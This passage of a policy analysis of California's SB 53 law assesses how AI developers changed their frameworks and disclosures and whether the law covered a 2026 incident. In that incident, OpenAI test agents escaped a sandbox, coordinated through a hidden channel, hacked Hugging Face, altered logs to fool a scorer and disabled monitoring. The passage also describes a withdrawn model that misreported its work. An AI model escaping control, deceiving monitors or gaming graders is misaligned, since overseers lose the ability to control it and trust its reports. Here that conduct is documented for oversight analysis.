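| Proposition 65 | Customers and the public | Companies removed some listed chemicals, sometimes for similar ones | Precautionary warnings that few people read |
| Children's Safe Products Act | The state, which publishes the reports | Unclear, because the state also restricted some chemicals | More reports as the duty reached more companies and chemicals |
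| Trans-fat label | Shoppers | A large fall in trans fat, with help from other pressures | Small amounts rounded to zero |
| Heart surgery report cards | Patients, doctors and hospitals | Some hospitals improved their care, but sicker patients fared worse | More illness on patients' records and, for some surgeons, healthier patients |
| Section 15(b) | The CPSC, mostly in confidence | Recalls and redesigned products | Late reports |

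Trans fat labels and surgeon report cards both gave the public a simple number, but the report cards had much worse results. The difference seems to be how hard it was to improve compared with gaming the number. Biscuit makers could switch to another oil for a modest sum, and the rounding rule let them hide only small amounts of trans fat. Surgeons could protect their scores immediately by declining risky patients, whereas becoming more skilful takes time. Publishing a number is therefore likely to work best where fixing the problem is the easiest way to improve the score.

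Manufacturers were more likely to change their products when cheap substitutes were available, but the substitutes were not always safer. The trans-fat label also listed saturated fat, so shoppers could see part of what replaced the trans fat. Proposition 65 required no warning about BPS, a substitute for BPA, before California listed it.

Private lawsuits gave Proposition 65 much of its force, but they also gave companies a reason to put up useless signs and lawyers a reason to accept poor settlements. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so it avoids those problems but loses the thousands of people who might otherwise look for violations. Section 15(b) also relies on its regulator, but the CPSC can seek a recall once it has the report, while Cal OES has no such power over an AI model.

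Five cases can't show how much each condition matters, especially as several conditions were present at once in the trans-fat case. But the cases do suggest which changes to expect from AI developers. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens is fairly easy to add, so a developer that must publish how often its model answers them may well add one. Making a model good at programming but bad at hacking is much harder. If a law made Heron's developer publish a hacking score, the developer would be more tempted to choose an easier test than to change the model.

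## How developers responded in the first year of SB 53

In the first year of SB 53, the law's visible effects were mostly on developers' paperwork, which may be easier to change than their models. Developers wrote new frameworks to comply, and a watchdog used OpenAI's frameworks to accuse the company of breaking the law. OpenAI's reports on its models, however, kept much the same structure as before. It is harder to show that SB 53 made any company test more thoroughly or build a different model.

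### What developers already published

Leading developers had safety policies before SB 53. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each company described the dangerous abilities it would test for and the safeguards it would add if a model had them. They also published system cards with test results for new models.

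Smaller or slower competitors were catching up before the law took effect. The *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, credits xAI and Meta with publishing their own frameworks. The index grades companies on evidence collected up to 8 November 2025. Its reviewers thought even the best companies lacked independent oversight and measurable thresholds.

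The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers out of 100, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. The researchers revised their criteria for 2025, which may explain part of the fall. The index also covers subjects that SB 53 does not, such as training data. Still, if developers disclose more in 2026, some of the improvement could be a recovery from the low scores of 2025 rather than an effect of SB 53.

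The number of published frameworks is a poor measure of SB 53's effect, because most of the large American developers would probably have had one in 2026 anyway. Better measures are whether the law changed what developers promised and whether they kept their promises once breaking them became illegal.

### Two documents instead of one

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI adopted the same arrangement in May 2026. It identifies its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the framework SB 53 requires. The document also serves as a public summary of the safety framework OpenAI maintains under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI continues to use its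 Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

SB 53 required a framework from 1 January, four months before OpenAI published this one. In the meantime, critics treated the Preparedness Framework as the plan OpenAI had to follow.

Keeping two documents has some advantages. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on a legal compute threshold. The company can therefore apply it to a small but capable model such as o1-mini, which SB 53 probably wouldn't cover. It can also experiment with a voluntary policy without every revision raising a legal question.

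But the split also lets a company keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that the state can most easily enforce. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies to a voluntary policy, but the attorney general would have to show that the company misled people. With the binding framework, he need only show that the company didn't do what it promised.

OpenAI makes a few firm commitments in the Frontier Governance Framework. It will evaluate covered models before deployment and record why it considers their remaining risks acceptable. It won't deploy a model whose risks exceed acceptable levels until it has added enough safeguards. It will publish material changes to the framework within 30 days, as SB 53 requires.

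Many of the other commitments leave OpenAI broad discretion. The company "may" ask outside experts for advice, adjusts its safeguards to a model's abilities "as appropriate", and decides what level of risk is acceptable. If it released a dangerous model after concluding in good faith that the risk was acceptable, the attorney general would struggle to identify a commitment it had broken.

Anthropic weakened its voluntary policy in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some companies made pausing depend on what their competitors did.

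SB 53 could not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pledge, because the company could have removed it from a binding framework too. The law might encourage such retreats by making firm promises riskier. However, Anthropic's pledge was in a voluntary document, and the conditions about competitors suggest companies worried more about falling behind than about enforcement by California's attorney general.

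### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

The first public dispute over compliance began five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the system card, OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a first for any of its launches, and said it was "activating the associated safeguards". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised in that framework not to release a High model until safeguards were in place.

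The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of leaving out some of those safeguards. They were meant to deal with misalignment, in which a model works against its developer's intentions (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Such a model might deceive its overseers, sabotage safety research or hide what it can do. The Midas Project argued that the High rating triggered these safeguards and that OpenAI appeared not to have implemented them before release.

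OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to its clarification in the system card. Based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, the company believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

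OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that can find security flaws but stops after a few minutes has less opportunity for sabotage than one that can work unsupervised for days. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, thought the text was clear and that OpenAI should have updated its plan before the release if it didn't intend to follow it. The Midas Project made the same point about timing. SB 53's duty to publish and justify changes is much weaker if a company can announce a narrower reading on launch day.

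OpenAI also treated uncertainty inconsistently. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but applied the rating as a precaution. It also had no definitive evidence about long-range autonomy, but in that case it concluded that the safeguards weren't necessary. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

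No official has publicly settled the argument. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards for large-scale use inside the company.

Under SB 53, a critic who would once have accused OpenAI of hypocrisy could accuse it of breaking state law, and a reporter had a reason to call the attorney general. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dashboard that the organization uses to track changes to companies' policies and alleged violations of them. Supporters of disclosure hoped for this sort of outside scrutiny, though in OpenAI's case it led to a disagreement about wording and no known change to the model.

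### GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and the missing risk tiers

The next dispute concerned the new framework OpenAI published in May. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times by not assigning any of these models the risk tiers in its framework.

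The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Midas Project was most concerned about loss of control, which OpenAI defines as being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A Tier 1 model can complete complex tasks but is less capable than a human expert, and it deceives people only in narrow situations when prompted to. A Tier 2 model roughly matches an expert and can reliably evade detection in many kinds of test. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and its developer can't reliably tell whether it is escaping human control.

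OpenAI had published other safety information about these models. It assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its Preparedness Framework and rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level. According to the Midas Project, the framework doesn't assess loss of control separately. Astra's documents discussed whether people could control and direct the model, and described a system for monitoring misaligned behaviour in real time, according to Capital.ro's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*. But they gave no tier for loss of control, so the Midas Project argued that outsiders couldn't tell whether Astra had the safeguards its tier required.

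OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was "confident" it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices meet particular regulations.

OpenAI has a better defence under the framework's text than the coverage suggests. The framework has no tiers for manipulation and labels most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, although Forlini describes it as a commitment to assign a tier in all four categories, with different safeguards for each tier. OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". It never expressly promises to publish a model's tier and doesn't attach specific safeguards to any of them. If OpenAI had announced that Astra was Tier 2 for loss of control, readers would have learned how it judged the risk but couldn't have checked whether Astra had the required safeguards.

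OpenAI states in its framework that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept a model's remaining risk. If nobody at the company considered which loss-of-control tier Astra belonged in, OpenAI seems to have skipped part of its own process. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone did, because Cal OES has no express power to demand the internal assessment.

Whatever OpenAI promises in its framework, SB 53 also requires it to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, including loss of control, in its transparency report. A description of a monitoring system covers a safeguard, but not how serious OpenAI judged the risk to be.

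OpenAI could answer that it also published test results. It reported in its safety overview that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting around controls. This is relevant evidence, but a comparison with an older model doesn't show how large the remaining risk is. A court would have to decide whether the published results count as a summary of the assessment.

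That ruling may not come for a long time. The attorney general's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, so it might not resolve either of the Midas Project's complaints.

The Midas Project noticed the missing tiers because OpenAI had described them in detail, which gives developers another reason to be vague. The sensible response would be to publish the tiers or explain why they don't apply, but deleting them from the next version would be easier.

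### Model reports before and after the law

Comparing reports on similar models released before and after 1 January 2026 tests SB 53's effect more directly. OpenAI's Codex models allow this comparison because the company released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex less than three months later.

In both introductions, OpenAI assesses the model under its Preparedness Framework for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. It treats both models as High in biology and neither as High in self-improvement. The categories and much of the wording stayed the same after SB 53 took effect.

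The main difference is the cybersecurity rating. In the earlier card, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was very capable but below High, and predicted that its models would cross the threshold soon. GPT-5.3-Codex then received the High rating and extra safeguards. OpenAI's existing policy already called for those safeguards once a model became capable enough, so SB 53 at most gave the company another reason to follow through.

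In September OpenAI was still organising its main assessments around the Preparedness Framework, which is why the Midas Project couldn't find the newer tiers. OpenAI did publish comparisons of how often Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. These are closely related to the risk of models evading control, which SB 53 covers, but OpenAI may have had other reasons to publish them. They came after the Hugging Face attack, and businesses also want to know whether an AI agent might delete their files.

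Anthropic's testing changed in some ways, according to the AI Safety Index. The December 2025 edition criticised the company for not including a human uplift trial in its latest risk assessment. Such a trial measures how much a model improves people's performance at a dangerous task, usually by comparing them with people without access to it. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, praised Anthropic's tests of whether its models could do AI research independently or scheme against their developers, and thought the company had tried hard to draw out these behaviours.

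Tests for scheming are relevant to SB 53 because a large developer's framework must address the risk that a model will get around oversight inside the company. But Anthropic also had practical reasons to run them as its models became more capable and did more work on their own. The index doesn't establish which reason mattered.

SB 53's effect on outside testing is harder to assess. The law requires large developers to report how far outside evaluators took part, which might encourage them to invite more. The July edition ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a wide range of external testers, but OpenAI already had a reputation for broad testing. The December edition reported that external reviewers across the industry weren't truly independent, and the July edition still found companies lacking independent audits.

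### What the safety grades can show

The Future of Life Institute's index is the easiest way to compare more companies, because an expert panel graded them shortly before SB 53 took effect and again around mid-2026. Overall scores run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | Overall score, December 2025 | Overall score, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
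| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B to C+ | C+ to B- | A- to B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | B to C+ | C+ both times | B to B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ both times | C+ to C | C to B- |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D to D+ | D+ to C- | D- to D+ |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D to D- | D+ to D | C to D |

The five companies did not improve most in the three areas closest to SB 53's requirements, which suggests that the law did not quickly transform the industry. Meta was the only company to improve in all three areas, and xAI got worse in all of them. Anthropic's framework improved, but its grades for risk assessment and information sharing fell.

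These grades are imprecise. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03 points. Six of the eight reviewers from December returned, one new reviewer joined, and each could decide how to weight the evidence. The institute also added two indicators, on military use and safety incidents, which could lower a company's overall score even if its testing and disclosures stayed the same.

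The institute also relies partly on a voluntary questionnaire. Meta didn't submit one for the December edition but did for July, and xAI did the opposite. Their scores changed the most of any companies in the table. Some of Meta's improvement and xAI's decline may therefore reflect how much they told the institute, especially since answering the survey is one of the indicators for information sharing.

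The Chinese companies in both editions provide a rough comparison, since California would find it harder to enforce SB 53 against them. The average score of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud fell from 1.04 to 0.74, while the average for the five American companies fell from 1.87 to 1.78. With three companies in one group and five in the other, a single company can change the result, so the difference is weak evidence that SB 53 prevented a larger decline in the United States. xAI's score fell by 0.52 points, almost as much as DeepSeek's, although xAI is American and had good reason to know about SB 53.

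The reviewers' written comments may be more informative than the scores. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller or updated frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that some frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds or didn't make clear who could stop a release. The institute had made similar complaints in December. These gaps are consistent with SB 53, which doesn't require numerical thresholds or give anyone at the company the power to stop a release.

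### Which changes came from SB 53?

The strongest evidence that SB 53 had an effect is OpenAI's own account of why it wrote the Frontier Governance Framework. In its announcement, OpenAI described the document as focused on specific regulatory obligations, and the framework lists SB 53 among them. The law was probably one reason OpenAI wrote it.

Both SB 53 and European rules appear to have influenced these changes. The thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage come from SB 53, as does the concern with models doing what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, isn't in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk but is one of the main risks in the EU's code. OpenAI's commitment to consider updating its reports every six months also appears in a passage about European rules. Google DeepMind added manipulation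 to its framework too, along with misalignment and internal deployment. SB 53 could have encouraged the last two additions but is unlikely to have prompted the first.

Release decisions are more important but harder to attribute to the law. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). A good safety law might produce this kind of decision.

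The people who explained the decision gave other reasons. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users about what it had done than its predecessor. She also said it was more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the cancellation part of the "normal course" of business and said the model would not have been good for users.

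Both reasons are commercially plausible, because customers don't want an assistant that claims to have finished work it never did. OpenAI was also dealing with the consequences of the Hugging Face attack, and had paused training on its most capable models the previous week after an agent got around its internet restrictions.

SB 53 may still have contributed to OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Releasing it would have required OpenAI to publish a transparency report, and in any summary of loss-of-control risks, the company might have had to explain why a newer model was more deceptive. Managers may have wanted to avoid that. But OpenAI was already publishing comparisons between its models, and neither Jain nor Altman mentioned the law in the remarks thezvi quotes.

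Federal restrictions that began in June had a much clearer effect than SB 53 because they directly made models less available. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department cited national security when it ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 under an export-control directive, days after the model's public release. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. SB 53 gives California no comparable power, so any effect it has on releases must come through developers' own decisions.

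OpenAI's support for stricter rules doesn't reveal much about those decisions either. In August it asked California to add requirements to SB 53, saying they would raise safety standards across the industry. Fortune (2026) also quoted an expert who questioned whether this was its only motive. OpenAI may want its rivals to accept costs it already bears, or it may believe the risks justify more regulation. Either could be true even if SB 53 had changed very little about its models.

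Some effects could go unseen by the public because SB 53 keeps much of its information confidential. A manager preparing the quarterly summary for Cal OES might find that nobody had tested a new internal model for sabotage, and order an evaluation. An employee's report through the anonymous channel might delay a release. Neither event would necessarily appear in a system card or change a company's grade. An internal record that a manager ordered a test because the summary was due would be better evidence of SB 53's effect than another year of framework updates.

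## The Hugging Face attack and the limits of incident reporting

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. A California official said that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in, though many people would expect an incident reporting law to cover it. The public found out because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion.

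### What happened and who knew about it

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on a set of problems called ExploitGym and had switched off safeguards that it uses in its public products. The agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that studied the agents' records at OpenAI's request, found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

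The damage was limited. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently linked to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Most of the dates in the table come from OpenAI's own investigation, as Forlini and Axios reported it.

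| Date in 2026 | What people knew or disclosed |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the unauthorised channel, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert led OpenAI staff to the same channel, but they let the test continue |
| 8 to 13 July | The agents carried out the main attack, which peaked from 11 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
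| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data |
| 19 July | One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood published theirs |

Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details it had come across, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI realised only then, almost by accident, that both companies were investigating the same event.

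SB 53's 15-day deadline would not have made OpenAI admit responsibility sooner, because a report counted from 20 July would have been due on 4 August, and OpenAI went public on 21 July. A rule that covered escapes that hurt nobody might have made more difference in June. If OpenAI had treated the 27 June alert as a reportable escape, a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have fallen on 30 June, eight days before the main attack began. Someone at OpenAI would have had to explain in writing why it was safe to continue the test, though a report alone would not have stopped it.

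### Was it a critical safety incident?

Two of SB 53's four categories, loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights, apply only if the incident causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI clearly lost control of its models, but nobody is known to have died or been injured, so both categories are easy to rule out. If the agents had broken into a hospital instead and a patient had died as a result, OpenAI would have had to report it, even if its own mistakes had been the same.

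It is less clear whether the attack falls under the category for a catastrophic risk that materialises. SB 53 lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and escapes from the developer's control, and the attack was both. But the law also sets a minimum scale, and the known losses at Hugging Face seem to be far below $1 billion.

In ordinary English, the risk of a billion-dollar loss hasn't materialised if the actual loss is a tiny fraction of that. A lawyer could still argue that the attack counts, because the statute refers to "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" without specifying how much harm. On this reading, OpenAI created a risk of a catastrophic cyberattack, a smaller cyberattack followed, and any harm it caused is enough. The enacted text of California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) also directs courts to interpret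 the act liberally. But the lawyer's reading would make the injury requirement for loss of control almost pointless, since most serious escapes would be reportable without it.

The best argument for a duty to report is that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring, which can be reportable even if nobody is hurt. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were looking for solutions to the test, which would be ordinary cheating. METR and Redwood later found that the agents could already produce the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to keep the automated scorer from detecting that they hadn't solved the problems legitimately. The agents also altered records of their own actions, which comes much closer to deceiving a developer's monitoring than stealing test answers does.

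OpenAI could reply that a scorer only grades the agents and isn't part of its controls or monitoring. That distinction is reasonable if the agents only wanted a better score. But OpenAI's staff would presumably use the same records to find out what the agents had done, so altering them could mislead people as well as the scorer.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That overstates the exclusion, which applies only to the deception category and only to tests designed to elicit deception against the developer. ExploitGym instead tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. A court could read the exclusion more broadly, to cover anything a model does during a test of its hacking ability, but a developer could then exempt some of its riskiest work by calling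 it an evaluation.

SB 53 also requires that the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it is harder to say whether it did. OpenAI called the attack "unprecedented" and wrote that it showed models' theoretical hacking abilities apply in the real world. That suggests greater risk, but it concerns the hacking more than the deception, and the statute doesn't specify a baseline for the increase. The attack is therefore arguably reportable as deception, but a developer could decide in good faith that it isn't.

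Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. METR and Redwood published their findings about concealment 16 days later, so he may not have had the facts most relevant to the deception category.

No report from OpenAI to Cal OES about the attack is publicly known, but OpenAI may have filed one, because Cal OES accepts these reports in confidence. KQED notes that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but the article doesn't identify them.

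A later discovery may fit the deception category better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If those agents were doing ordinary work, the exclusion for tests wouldn't apply. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the agents had used deception and whether they had shown a materially increased catastrophic risk.

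The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly but doesn't give a clear answer either. Its definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the AI law research group LawAI, finds that only harm to property or the environment could plausibly apply to the Hugging Face attack. The answer would then depend on whether copying a company's private code counts as serious harm to its property.

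### How other incidents became public

OpenAI disclosed another escape on 20 July, the day before it admitted the Hugging Face attack. It had paused an unreleased model that got out of its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. KQED reported that week that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed such failures, but warned that Google DeepMind, Meta and others might have had failures they hadn't disclosed.

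That warning was justified. Within weeks, both Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's admission, which suggests that OpenAI's incident led Anthropic to re-examine its own tests or to talk about them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also announced a serious failure to contain its agents, according to LawAI.

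This resembles what economists call unravelling, in which each disclosure makes the companies that stay silent look worse. Admitting a failure is also less embarrassing after a rival has admitted a larger one. But companies seem to have disclosed these incidents because of Hugging Face's announcement and what followed, and none of the accounts attributes the disclosures to a duty to report to the state. SB 53 had been in force since January, but it wouldn't have required Anthropic to report an April break-in if nobody was hurt and the model hadn't deceived the company.

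The public may have waited much longer to learn about an incident in Australia. California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, written in September, lists a break-in at a non-public portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, among the incidents OpenAI had admitted since July. If these are the same event, up to three months may have passed before it became public. The list also includes a German wiki that agents had used as a hidden message board and the leak of 53 ChatGPT users' images.

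OpenAI found some of the later incidents itself, and outside researchers found others, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. Outsiders can find an agent's messages on a public website, but they are unlikely to learn about an agent that escapes its test environment but stays within OpenAI's network unless the company discloses it.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, neither under SB 53. The first relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission.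 The second claim is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which in California law is something that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

Bonta had practical reasons to use these older laws. OpenAI may not have broken SB 53's reporting rule, and under that law Bonta can only seek fines. In this case he wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its agents and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. He also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53 expressly preserves such remedies under other laws.

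California could still use SB 53 indirectly in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" practices, which lets plaintiffs sue over violations of other statutes. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would be an obvious choice for the state to cite, but news coverage of the complaint doesn't mention it.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far less than SB 53's maximum of $1 million. If the court counted 80 violations, each of the two named OpenAI companies would owe $200,000. The total could be much higher if the court counted misleading statements separately, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company.

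OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests, according to the complaint, but it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Some of these losses of control may have been minor, so Bonta's description of the Hugging Face attack as one of "80 known incidents" could give the mistaken impression that there were 80 similar attacks.

The state attorney general's office asked OpenAI about incidents and learned of at least 53 that the company hadn't made public. Cal OES might have known about some of them from confidential reports, but SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report most escapes in which nobody was hurt.

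The two sides disagree about how well OpenAI cooperated. Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, or in October, according to IBTimes UK. His office says it still doesn't know how large the problem is because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions about the incidents. According to KPBS, the state also accuses the company of stonewalling the investigation and discouraging staff from speaking up about safety.

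OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told reporters that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. He said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the company's published technical reports and strengthened safeguards. Other developers had similar failures, which may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry but doesn't show that they were adequate.

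The nuisance claim looks harder to prove, because the harms that would affect the most people haven't happened. The complaint refers to possible cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals, and the state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. The claim about misleading statements is more conventional. According to CBS News, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight. OpenAI's report shows that staff saw a warning sign on 27 June and let the test continue.

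By publishing a candid report, OpenAI gave the state evidence to use against it. Wagner described the same problem with toxic chemicals, where a company that investigates thoroughly may help the people who sue it. Other developers may learn from the lawsuit to publish less about their own failures. They could equally learn to act on alerts before there is a failure to report, especially since Hugging Face had already exposed the attack. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

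Other states also began questioning OpenAI without a law like SB 53. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, and Pennsylvania joined 15 states in demanding more information from it, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Attorneys general can use their ordinary powers, but only after someone alerts them that there is something to investigate.

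### What changed after the attack

OpenAI made larger changes after the attack than any that can be traced to SB 53. It deactivated the research model that led the attack, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. It also tightened controls on its systems and accepted that this would slow its research. Its technical report set out plans for more isolated testing, a centralised response to incidents, and closer monitoring of the reasoning that models write out while they work.

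OpenAI also concluded that safeguards it already used in its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If so, it had a way to detect the attack but wasn't using it during its own tests.

OpenAI also slowed its work on new models. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it said it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning it uses to prepare models for release, a form of training that rewards models for completing tasks. It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Axios reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra's release while it re-evaluated its safety practices. OpenAI was cautious partly because of the Hugging Face attack and partly because it thought Astra might reach the company's highest risk level for cybersecurity.

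The new controls seem to have improved detection more than containment. On 20 September, an agent allegedly escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, according to California's complaint, whereas in July it had taken 12 days from the start of the main attack to discover what its agents had done. But the training run didn't stop automatically, and staff intervened only two hours later. OpenAI then paused training on its most capable models again.

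These changes are better evidence for the effect of exposure than of SB 53. OpenAI attributed them to the attack, and the state official responsible for receiving reports thought the law hadn't required a report. SB 53 may still have had some influence, because its ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk gives a company another reason to admit that its agents were responsible. But OpenAI could also expect Hugging Face or the police to trace the attack eventually.

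It is hard to know what OpenAI would have done if Hugging Face hadn't noticed the break-in. The alert on 19 July suggests that OpenAI might have discovered it anyway and then made many of the same technical changes. But OpenAI would have had much less reason to disclose the break-in, and the dozens of unpublished losses of control suggest that it often didn't tell the public. Those incidents may have been less serious, but outsiders can't check whether they were.

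The attack also changed what politicians wanted. On 4 September, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws called on AI companies to negotiate a voluntary pact on the pace of development, with independent verification. They said the technology would probably advance faster than governments could act, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Two weeks later, Newsom asked for a wider definition of a reportable incident, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

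## Proposals for fuller disclosure at each stage of development

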